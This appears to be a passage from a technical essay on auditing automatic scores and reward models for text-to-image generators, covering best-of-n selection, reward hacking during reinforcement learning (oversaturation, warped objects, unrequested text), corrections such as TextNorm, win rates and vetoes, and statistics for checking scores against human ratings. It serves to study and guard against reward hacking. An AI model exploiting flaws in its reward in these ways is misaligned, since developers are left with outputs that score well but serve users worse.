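Without the flaw, quality rises half as fast as the score, but a larger batch still gives a better image. With the flaw, quality peaks at a batch size of about 11. By 64 it is slightly below that of a random pick, and a batch of 256 contains at least one garish image 92% of the time. In general, quality falls when higher scores indicate worse images among those that already score highly. Rerunning the score wouldn't remove this bias.

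Training can do more damage than selection because it changes the generator. A defect that affects one image in 100 before training can affect most images afterwards, and training can also introduce defects that the original generator would almost never produce.

### TIA2 and a correction based on confidence

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this problem. Its benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts with 50 images each from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and about 42% of the images matched by majority vote. PickScore scored a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt 76% of the time. On counting prompts, such as "three deer", ImageReward did so 66% of the time and CLIP 60%.

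Kim and colleagues also used each score to pick the best image from sets of 16, 64 and 256. In their examples, the images picked using BLIP-2, an image-text matching model, get worse as the number of images to choose from grows. Some other scores pick images in which an object is only partly visible.

Their correction, TextNorm, asks how much better an image fits its own prompt than it fits similar prompts. If r(p, I) is the original score, p₀ the prompt and p₁ to p_m the alternatives, the new score is

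exp(r(p₀, I) / τ) / [exp(r(p₀, I) / τ) + sum over j of exp(r(p_j, I) / τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the score reacts to differences. Suppose the prompt asks for three apples and the alternatives ask for two and four. A glossy image scores 5.0 for three apples, 4.9 for two and 4.8 for four, while a plain image scores 4.6, 3.0 and 3.2. With τ = 1, the glossy image gets 0.37 and the plain one 0.69. The original score preferred the glossy image, but it hardly distinguished between the three counts.

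Any bonus that an image gets under every prompt cancels out of this formula, so TextNorm removes much of the reward for gloss. It also removes any reward for good technical quality. In reinforcement learning, a generator makes images and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters found that training this way with TextNorm gave much better prompt match than training with ImageReward or PickScore, but lower image quality. The missing reward for technical quality probably contributed to the lower quality, though Kim and colleagues suspect a different cause, that they had tuned TextNorm on human labels which mainly reflected prompt match. With a gentler method, fine-tuning on selected images, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt match as it lost, at similar quality.

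The confidence correction accounts for only part of the improvement. On TIA2, it raised PickScore's result from 76% to 78%, and adding ImageReward as a second model raised it to 82%. Kim and colleagues also took the prompts for training and human evaluation from the benchmark they had used to tune TextNorm.

### Artefacts that raise or escape the score

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, an image generator with 1 billion parameters, on different rewards: the preference model HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects; and ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt. They also combined HPS with the detector.

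Training on a score raised that score and related ones, but often lowered others. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images, and adding the detector didn't prevent this. The detector and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

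To test whether reward models detect such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. In the table's accuracy figures, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
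| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

On Hong and colleagues' pairs, HPS was no better than guessing, and the aesthetics predictor scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. Yet HPS-v2.1 and the aesthetics predictor both exceeded 90% when Chen and colleagues tested them on images with added blur or a repainted body part. The tests aren't fully comparable, because Hong and colleagues' pairs may also differ in looks, but the gap is very large. Success on damage added by testers is therefore weak evidence that a score can detect the defects generators produce.

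Grounding DINO and ORM mostly failed in another way, by giving both images the same score. A detector that only checks for a tennis racket does not penalise a warped one that it still recognises, so training with it does nothing to prevent the warping.

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They ask a small VLM whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used an automatic procedure to reword the question to separate clean from flawed images in a set of about 200. They don't say whether this set overlaps with the 202 test pairs. If it does, the 80% is too high.

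Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised GPT-4o's realism grades in all ten combinations of reward and generator size. For the 1-billion-parameter generator trained with HPS, the realism grade rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetics grade fell from 0.61 to 0.55. However, no people compared the trained generators, and GPT-4o may miss some of the same artefacts as the smaller VLM.

After training with HPS alone, the smaller generator had artefacts, but GPT-4o still graded its images as more realistic overall (0.45, up from 0.36). HPS training lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's realism grade from 0.55 to 0.47. Whether the reward helps or harms apparently depends on how strong the generator already is, which complicates the account of reward hacking.

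### How normalisation magnifies small differences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame some reward hacking on the way training uses the scores. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt. Training then makes each image more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

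Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. The two invented groups below have the same advantages, although the differences in one are a hundred times larger than in the other.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal scores | 0.281 | 0.282 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Widely spread scores | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Advantage in either group | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

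Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. If the small differences are noise, they favour different features from one group to the next, so their effects largely cancel over many updates. A bias does more harm because it favours the same feature each time. If the score gives slightly more saturated images an extra 0.001, and the images would otherwise score nearly the same, every group pushes the generator towards saturation at full strength. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, they drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

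Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A VLM compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents the magnification because win rates are more spread out than scores. But Pref-GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give exactly the same advantages as the scores did.

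Win rates limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, one image with an extreme score can get an advantage of up to 2.65 when raw scores are used. With win rates, an image that beats all the others gets 1.53 if the others are ranked consistently. An exploit that adds 10 points to an image's score therefore gets no larger an advantage than one that adds just enough to win every comparison.

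An experiment with UnifiedReward partly separates the effect of changing the method from the effect of changing the judge. Wang and colleagues first trained on its scores, then on win rates calculated from the same scores, and the win rates substantially reduced the images' drift towards darkness. On UniGenBench, their benchmark of prompt match, the result rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to the VLM that compares pairs directly raised it to 69.5. Win rates may make training more stable, but most of the measured improvement in prompt match came from using a different judge.

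### Votes, rubrics and a veto

Ban and colleagues found that even a preference model trained on about 5 million votes cannot safely be optimised alone. Training FLUX.2-dev on it kept raising the reward, but even at the best checkpoint, a VLM judge preferred the new images to the original generator's only 51% of the time. On faithfulness to the prompt, the new images lost more often than they won, and this got worse as training continued. Training only on the checklist of yes/no questions about the prompt did worse, with a win rate of 37%.

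The method combines the two rewards after standardising each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also adds a second checklist for unwanted content, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background, but applies this checklist only when the prompt calls for strict adherence. The win rate was 64% with that restriction and 60% without it.

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring exploits: unrequested garbled text, and photorealism in place of a requested style such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector for each. The photorealism detector uses a VLM to compare the image with one from the original generator, because the drift may not be visible in a single image.

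When a detector finds an exploit, it cancels any positive preference reward. If z is the standardised preference reward, and v is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

z − v × max(z, 0)

Under the veto, an image with garbled text and a z of 1.5 gets 0, while such an image with a z of −0.5 keeps its −0.5. The veto adds no reward for avoiding exploits, so the generator can't raise its reward merely by satisfying the detectors. When Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward, the win rate was 53%, compared with 63% for the veto.

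The veto didn't improve the overall result, however, since training without it had already reached 64%. With the veto, faithfulness accounted for 16% of the generator's wins instead of 9%, and clean text for 9% instead of 3%. Averaging the weights of the two trained generators gave 66%.

Human votes on the Arena leaderboard provide stronger evidence that the method works. The original FLUX.2-dev has a rating of 1,133, the version without the veto 1,190 and the averaged version 1,202. The averaged version's 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original and is well outside the margin of error. Its 12-point lead over the version without the veto is not, so these votes don't establish that the veto helps. Ban and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

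These are new votes on new images, but they come from the same leaderboard as the votes the preference model is based on. They show that Arena's users like the images more, but they don't show that the images match their prompts better.

### When one model supplies both the reward and the evaluation

A circular evaluation uses the same model to train a generator and to grade the result. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) deliberately ran such evaluations for inpainting, with nine reward models. For each masked image, an inpainting model produced 16 candidates. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the "preferred" and "dispreferred" training examples. All nine reward models, plus GPT-4 as an outside judge, then graded the trained inpainting models.

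The table shows some of the results for BrushNet, one of the two inpainting models, on the BrushBench test set.

| Training pairs chosen by | HPSv2 score | HPSv3 score | PickScore | GPT-4 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.51 | 5.75 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| HPSv3 | 27.76 | 6.01 | 22.18 | 80.6 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 5.75 | 22.25 | 82.7 |

Each of the three preference models gives its highest score to the version trained on its own choices, so a developer who used only one of them would always conclude that the model they used was the best reward. GPT-4's grades differ across the three versions. Training on PickScore's pairs raised the grade by 3.3 points and training on HPSv2's raised it by 0.5, while training on random pairs changed it by 0.2.

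With FLUX.1 Fill, the other inpainting model, GPT-4 instead gave its highest grade to the version trained with HPSv2. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' starting points. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid images, and PickScore to more subdued ones. BrushNet's images were already vivid and FLUX.1 Fill's were plain, so each model benefited from training with the score biased in the opposite direction.

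Evaluating a model with the score used to train it is circular, but a failure to improve can still be informative. On BrushBench, training with VQAScore lowered the average VQAScore of both inpainting models, and Shen and colleagues conclude that VQAScore isn't a reliable evaluator here. But the changes were tiny, and the training could be at fault. If the 16 candidates match the prompt about equally well, their scores differ mostly by noise, and training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates won't improve the model.

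Developers can also introduce circularity by using the score they are optimising to decide when to stop training. Kim and colleagues did this when they kept the earliest checkpoint at which the most images outscored the original generator's. A biased score therefore determined both the direction of training and its length.

### How independent a held-out score is

A held-out score, one not used in training, avoids circularity only if its errors differ from those of the training score. In the table above, training on pairs chosen with HPSv2 would have looked successful if judged by HPSv3. The HPSv3 score rose by 0.23, 87% as much as when the pairs were chosen with HPSv3 itself. By contrast, PickScore rose only 3% as much as when the pairs were chosen with PickScore. HPSv3 is the successor to HPSv2, and the two probably share many biases.

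In the best-of-n example without the rare flaw, the image chosen at n = 256 has a score 4 points above average but a quality only 2 points above. If a second score is equally accurate and its errors correlate at 0.8 with those of the first, it rates the chosen image 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points above average. That would seem to confirm 90% of the gain, when only half is real. A score with unrelated errors would give the correct value of 2 on average.

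Wang and colleagues treated PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor as independent quality metrics. All three rose slightly for the generator trained with HPSv2, even though its images were oversaturated. These scores may come from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse, but UniGenBench fell from 61.3 to 58.8 and GenEval from 62.9 to 59.3. Both benchmarks check whether an image meets specific requirements of the prompt instead of predicting what people like.

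Held-out preference models can still indicate a possible problem. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, PickScore did not improve consistently as the training rewards rose. A flat held-out score is a reason to look at the images, but a rising one is only weak evidence of improvement, especially if the scoring model was trained on similar votes.

Combining several scores in the training reward has the same limitation. Shen and colleagues' ensemble, which averages the rankings from all the reward models, did nearly as well as the best single reward for both inpainting models, according to GPT-4's grades on BrushBench. Averaging partly cancels opposite biases, such as those of HPSv2 and PickScore, but the generator can still exploit biases that the reward models share, such as the preference for attractive faces.

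### Checks during optimisation

The most direct check is to show people images from the current checkpoint next to images from the original generator, made from the same prompts, without saying which is which. One group of raters should judge which image matches the prompt better, and a separate group which image they like more, since optimisation can improve one while worsening the other. With 400 independent pairs, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points. If the training score keeps rising between checkpoints but the human win rate doesn't, further training is probably exploiting errors in the score.

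Developers should repeat the property tests on images from the current checkpoint (accurate and inaccurate, clean and distorted), because the original test images may contain few of the new defects. It is also worth having someone inspect the highest-scoring images, where exploits are most likely to appear, and the images that lost to the original generator, as Ban and colleagues did.

The held-out score should differ from the training reward in both its data and its method, and it must not be used to make decisions about training. For a generator trained with a preference model, a question-based metric is a better choice than another preference model. Ban and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts and the same judge to choose the best of five checkpoints and to report its win rate. If the checkpoints were equally good, this selection would inflate the win rate by up to about 1.5 points,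 and less if their errors are similar. When they tested the chosen checkpoints on 791 other prompts, the averaged generator's win rate was 60% instead of 66%. They attribute the smaller gain to simpler prompts, but only new prompts of the original kind could show how much of the drop came from selection.

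## Running a full audit and reading the result

A full audit measures property tracking, repeatability and human agreement on the same images. Results from separate test sets don't combine well, because all three measures depend on how varied the images are.

*A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) is an early example of a combined test. It compared metrics on agreement with human ratings, how often matching text-image pairs outscored mismatched ones, stability and speed. For the mismatch test, it favoured pairs with high metric scores to avoid badly generated images. This gives a metric some influence over its own test set, so choosing the images before scoring any of them is safer.

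### The order of work

The tester first writes down the score's intended use, the target property and the results that would count as failure. The sizes in the table are a reasonable starting point for auditing one property.

| Step | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose images | 200 prompts with six images each, from the generators the score will judge | 1,200 images |
| Label the property | Errors in every image, with a second labeller for 200 images | Property labels and their error rate |
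| Collect human ratings | Five raters per image, with some hidden repeats | Average ratings and their repeatability |
| Score the images | Two runs of each score and one of a control score | Scores and their repeatability |
| Analyse | All of the above | Correlations, corrections and intervals |

The labellers and raters should be different people, and neither group should see the scores. *ScoreDial* (2026), which presents a method for setting one visual attribute of an image to a requested value, has a good rating protocol. In one study, 15 people rated how slip-resistant the tyres in 40 images looked, without knowing the requested values. Eight hidden repeats showed how consistent each rater was. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who used only one or two points of the scale, or whose repeated ratings differed by more than two points on average. Nobody was excluded.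 Without rules set in advance, a tester could raise agreement by dropping raters who lowered it.

The number of raters an audit needs depends on the task. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, one person's ratings had a repeatability of 0.784 and the average of 12 people's had 0.978, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The average of five would have reached 0.95. But if one person's ratings have a repeatability of only 0.19, as on the difficult DrawBench prompts, the average of five reaches 0.54. A pilot on a few dozen images can show how many raters are needed.

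If the judge is expensive, the second scoring run can cover only a random sample. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of text grading, reran 10% of its items to measure run-to-run differences. In its main runs, the judges considered one criterion at a time to limit halo effects.

The control score shows how often a score can agree with people without measuring the target. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built a model that was given only the surface form of texts. It reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. For prompt match, an aesthetics predictor can again serve as the control. If it agrees with people almost as often as the alignment metric does, the metric's agreement is poor evidence that it tracks prompt match.

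Before the analysis, the tester subtracts each prompt's average from its scores, labels and ratings, so that differences in level between prompts don't affect the correlations. The tester must also compute the repeatabilities from these centred values. They are usually lower than repeatabilities from the raw values, because centring removes real differences between prompts but leaves most of the noise.

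The tester should also set some prompts aside if the audit will help improve the judge. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to make interactive lessons as web pages, used agreement with human ratings both to choose its judge's instructions and to verify the judge. If it used the same ratings for both, the reported agreement is probably somewhat too high.

### Intervals from resampling prompts

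To calculate a 95% interval for a result, the tester draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, and includes all the images, labels, ratings and scores for each prompt every time it is drawn. The tester then recalculates everything, including the repeatabilities and corrections, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single images instead would treat images for the same prompt as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow.

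To compare two scores, the tester calculates the difference between them in each sample, so that both are always based on the same prompts. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) did this with 10,000 samples in *One Model, Many Modes*, to compare ways of getting more creative text from language models. They point out that their intervals cover variation across prompts, but not across repeated judging or repeated runs of their method.

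Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, explain that what is resampled limits what can be concluded. Resampling only the inputs gives an interval for the same generators on new inputs. A claim about new generators requires resampling the generators as well. This matters for correlations over a handful of generators, because adding prompts barely narrows the interval for new generators. When *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) scored many more texts than people had judged, the intervals from resampling only the generators shrank by 1% and 6% on its two datasets.

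Raters are a sample too, and *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) resamples them together with the scenes. This is appropriate when the conclusion should also hold for people other than those raters.

### Three invented scores

Suppose an audit of prompt match produces the results below. All the numbers are invented. The property labels are exact. The average ratings of how much people like each image have a repeatability of 0.88 and correlate with the labels at 0.40. The last two columns apply the correction for attenuation.

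| Score | Repeatability | With property | With people | With property, corrected | With people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Score A correlates with people's ratings at only 0.35, and correcting for noise raises this only to 0.38, so the poor agreement arises because A measures something other than what people like. That isn't a fault in a measure of prompt match, since even the exact labels correlate with these ratings at only 0.40. A's weakness is that about 40% of its repeatable variance (1 − 0.77²) is unrelated to prompt match, and the tester should find out where that variance comes from.

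Score B looks mediocre before the correction. Averaging ten runs would raise its repeatability to 0.81, its correlation with people to about 0.66 and its correlation with the property to about 0.74. More runs could raise its correlation with people to at most 0.73, because the human ratings are also noisy. The tester should check the prediction by running B ten times on part of the set.

Score C is a preference score and barely tracks prompt match. Its correlation with people's judgments is 0.80, the highest of the three, so someone could cite that figure when publishing it as a measure of prompt match.

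Correction makes the estimates less certain, especially for a noisy score. With 1,200 images, the rough 95% interval for corrected agreement with people is 0.32 to 0.44 for A and 0.65 to 0.90 for B. Resampling prompts could give wider intervals if images from the same prompt have similar errors.

### Regressing the score on the property and the ratings

People care about prompt match to some extent, so a score can correlate with their ratings just because both follow the property. A regression helps to separate the two. After rescaling all three variables to have a standard deviation of 1, the tester fits

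score = β₁ × property + β₂ × human rating + remainder

β₁ = (r_sp − r_sh × r_ph) / (1 − r_ph²)

β₂ = (r_sh − r_sp × r_ph) / (1 − r_ph²)

where r_sp is the correlation between score and property, r_sh between score and human rating, and r_ph between property and human rating. The invented scores give these coefficients.

| Score | Property (β₁) | Human rating (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.06 |
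| B | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.88 |

A's second coefficient is close to zero. Among images that match the prompt equally well, A scores the ones people like barely higher, so nearly all of its agreement with people comes from prompt match. B's coefficients are small because its scores are noisy. When calculated from the corrected correlations, they rise to 0.60 and 0.52, so B's scores track both prompt match and liking.

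C has a negative coefficient for the property, so among images people like equally, it gives lower scores to the more accurate ones. An inaccurate image that is as popular as an accurate one probably looks better, and C seems to score images by how they look.

Noisy ratings distort the regression. If a score equals people's long-run ratings exactly, its coefficient for the property should be 0. But with one rater whose repeatability is 0.6, the coefficient is 0.19, because the property labels supply information that the noisy ratings lack. With five such raters, it falls to 0.06.

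The regression in *Evaluating the Evaluators* ran in the opposite direction, predicting human ratings from the metrics. That can help a developer combine metrics, as *AutoMetrics* does for text, but it doesn't show what any one metric tracks.

### Several properties and several methods

A judge may give separate scores for prompt match and looks without judging them separately. Campbell and Fiske proposed a table of correlations that can reveal this, with a row and a column for every combination of property and method. In this invented example, the methods are a panel of people and a VLM judge, and the values in brackets are repeatabilities.

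| | People: match | People: looks | Judge: match | Judge: looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: match | (0.88) | | | |
| People: looks | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Judge: match | 0.45 | 0.60 | (0.90) | |
| Judge: looks | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 | (0.92) |

The judge's match score should correlate most strongly with people's ratings of match. That correlation is only 0.45, compared with 0.60 for people's ratings of looks and 0.75 for the judge's own looks score. Both of the judge's scores apparently measure looks. People's ratings of match and looks correlate at only 0.30, so the link between match and looks in these images is too weak to explain the 0.75.

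This works only if the methods are truly different. Ross and colleagues found that TIFA, VPEval and DSG correlate with one another, but they used the same language model to write the questions for all three metrics and the same visual question answering model to answer them. Mistakes by either model could therefore appear in all three scores and raise the correlations.

Xiao and colleagues made such a table for text summaries from 17 generators, using three experts' ratings of the summaries on four qualities. The experts' coherence ratings correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.81, but each expert's coherence and relevance ratings correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71. The coherence score from G-Eval, a language-model judge, correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and at 0.75 with their fluency ratings. With 17 generators, a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance, but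 G-Eval's scores for different qualities also often correlated with one another above 0.70.

When two properties merge like this, Xiao and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether they are distinct, reviewing the raters' instructions, and checking whether the test items can separate them. Strong correlations don't always indicate a halo effect, since a good generator may do well on every property.

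People and the judge also have to rate the same items in the same way. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, language models showed weaker halo effects than people on two essay sets where both used the same scoring scheme. The models' medians on the study's halo measure were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. An initial comparison had suggested the opposite, with the models averaging 0.26 against a human baseline of 0.15.

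Some image studies have already collected suitable ratings. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) collected ratings from at least five people per image, with questions on prompt match, photorealism, aesthetics and originality. A judge can pass an audit for one property and fail it for another. In *ImagenWorld*, which compares a VLM with people on four criteria, the VLM agreed with people on prompt relevance about as well as people agreed with one another, but it was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text.

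### High repeatability and low agreement in a published case

Chen, He and colleagues report a pattern like Score A's, although their metrics grade text and are compared with one another instead of with human judgments. They measured the diversity of language models' answers in three ways. A judge model rated sets of ten answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5. An embedding metric measured the average distance between the answers' vectors, and an n-gram metric measured how much of each answer's wording didn't appear in the other nine. They averaged each metric over the prompts within each of 60 conditions, each a combination of model, dataset and sampling method.

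To measure repeatability, they randomly split the prompts into two halves 500 times, each time correlating the 60 averages from one half with those from the other. After a Spearman-Brown correction to the full set of prompts, the repeatabilities were at least 0.984. Yet the three metrics correlated with one another at only 0.55 to 0.67. Noise of this size would allow a correlation of up to about 0.98, and correcting for it raises 0.67 only to 0.68. The limited number of conditions makes the 0.67 uncertain, but a rough 95% interval around it reaches only about 0.79. Noise therefore can't explain the disagreement between the averages.

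Chen, He and colleagues conclude that each metric measures a somewhat different aspect of diversity. That may be true, but there are other possible explanations. The n-gram metric is already near its maximum when the judge gives a 2 or 3, so it can't separate the most diverse sets well. In a separate check on one dataset, the judge also rated diversity 0.62 to 1.16 points higher than four other judge models did, and it agreed only weakly with them. A bias like this would appear in both halves of the prompts and raise the repeatability. No people rated the answers, so the analysis can't establish which metric is right.

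It also doesn't rule out noise in individual scores. For novelty, the judge and the embedding metric correlated at 0.91 over the 60 conditions, but at only 0.38 among answers to the same prompt. The judge's condition averages had a repeatability of 0.991, but each average covers about 97 prompts, and applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives only about 0.5 for one prompt. Noise could explain much of the disagreement within prompts. Testing this would require running the judge again on the same answers.

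### Which evidence each use requires

| Use | Evidence required | Tolerable failure | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking generators | Similar bias for all the generators | Noise on single images | The lead and its interval; each generator's bias against human labels |
| Choosing one image | Correct order within a prompt; good repeatability on single images | Different score levels for different prompts | Quality of the chosen image compared with a random pick, at the actual batch size |
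| Filtering data | Correct decisions at the threshold, across prompts | Wrong order far from the threshold | Bad images kept and good images dropped, by type of prompt and by group of people shown |
| Training | Property tests and human comparisons on images from the trained generator | Moderate noise; different score levels for different prompts | Human results at each checkpoint; a held-out score; how often images for a prompt tie |

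If the target is prompt match, Score A is the best candidate for choosing images. A single run of Score B could be enough to rank generators over a thousand prompts, but B also rises with how much people like an image, so it may favour a generator whose images are prettier but no better at matching the prompt. B needs several runs to choose a single image. Score C is suitable only if the aim is to please people similar to the raters. These results are not enough to approve any of the scores for training, which can introduce new defects.

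If the scores will be used to rank generators, people need to label images from every generator. In *Blending Concepts*, the two judge models agreed on the order of the top five generators, but the human check covered only two generators, so it can't show whether the judges are biased for or against the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main judge's ratings differed from people's by less than 0.8 points on average. Giving every image the average human rating would produce an error of about 0.8 if human ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.

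Circular evaluation is a risk when choosing images as well as in training. *TTS-VAR* (2025) used several reward models to choose among partly finished images. In one setting, choosing with HPS gave the highest HPS score, but choosing with ImageReward gave a better GenEval result (74.4% against 72.6%). *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) evaluates finished images with each benchmark's own metrics instead of the reward that guided the selection. If the evaluator's content filter blocks an image, the paper removes that prompt for every method to keep the prompts the same.

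Filtering depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. In *CogEvol*, the reward, rescaled to 0–1, averaged 0.54 on pages that people rated 0.25 on average. A filter set at 0.5 would keep many pages that people consider poor. The share of bad items also matters. If 20% of the images in a dataset are inaccurate, and a filter keeps 90% of the accurate images and 30% of the inaccurate ones, about 8% of the remaining images are inaccurate.

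A training reward must also distinguish between the images in a group. *CogEvol* points out that a model can't learn from outputs that all get the same score. Its developers therefore changed their judge's instructions and then checked agreement with human ratings on 128 pages.

### When the audit cannot decide

With one rater per image and no repeats, the tester can't estimate how noisy the ratings are. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) sensibly keeps its training reward separate from its held-out evaluators, but its human check used 30 prompts and a single annotator, one of its authors. Score A's correlation with people is 0.35. Corrected for noise, it becomes 0.38 if the ratings have a repeatability of 0.88, but 0.72 if their repeatability is 0.25. A measures something people don't much care about in the first case, but may agree with them quite well in the second.

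Too few images cause a similar problem. With 90 images, the interval for Score B's corrected agreement with people would run from about 0.4 to above 1, too wide to distinguish a good but noisy score from a mediocre one. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) has 46 image pairs and, so far, no human ratings. Its two judges correlate at 0.62 on semantic correctness, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.77. The paper cautions against treating the scores as calibrated measurements before humans have validated them.

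A contested property is harder to deal with because more data may not help. Suppose half the raters consider simple images elegant and the other half prefer ornate ones, and the two groups' ratings are unrelated. A score that correlates perfectly with the first group's ratings has a correlation of 0 with the second group's and 0.71 with the average of both. That average can be highly repeatable even though it represents neither group's idea of elegance. The tester can report the score's agreement with each group separately, but someone has to decide which meaning of "elegant" the score should measure.

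The audit also can't show which of two properties a score follows if they almost always occur together. If the property labels and human ratings correlate at 0.95 instead of 0.40, the standard errors of the regression coefficients are about three times as large. More images of the same kind would reduce these standard errors only slowly. Adding images in which the two properties differ, such as attractive images with errors and dull images without any, is more efficient.
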